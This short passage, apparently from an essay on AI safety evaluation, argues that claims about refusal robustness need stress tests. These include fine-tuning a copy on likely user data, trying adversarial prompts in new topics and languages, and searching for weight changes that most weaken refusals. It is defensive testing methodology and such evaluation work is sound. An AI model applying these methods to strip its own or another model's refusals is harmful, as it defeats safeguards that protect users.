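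A developer who wants to claim that refusals will survive further training should therefore train a copy of the model on the kind of data users are likely to supply, then measure refusals again. To claim that refusals extend to unfamiliar requests, the developer needs to test new topics, languages and phrasings, including prompts from people trying to defeat the refusals. If an adversary could alter the weights, the developer also needs to search for the change that most weakens refusals instead of relying on random lesions.
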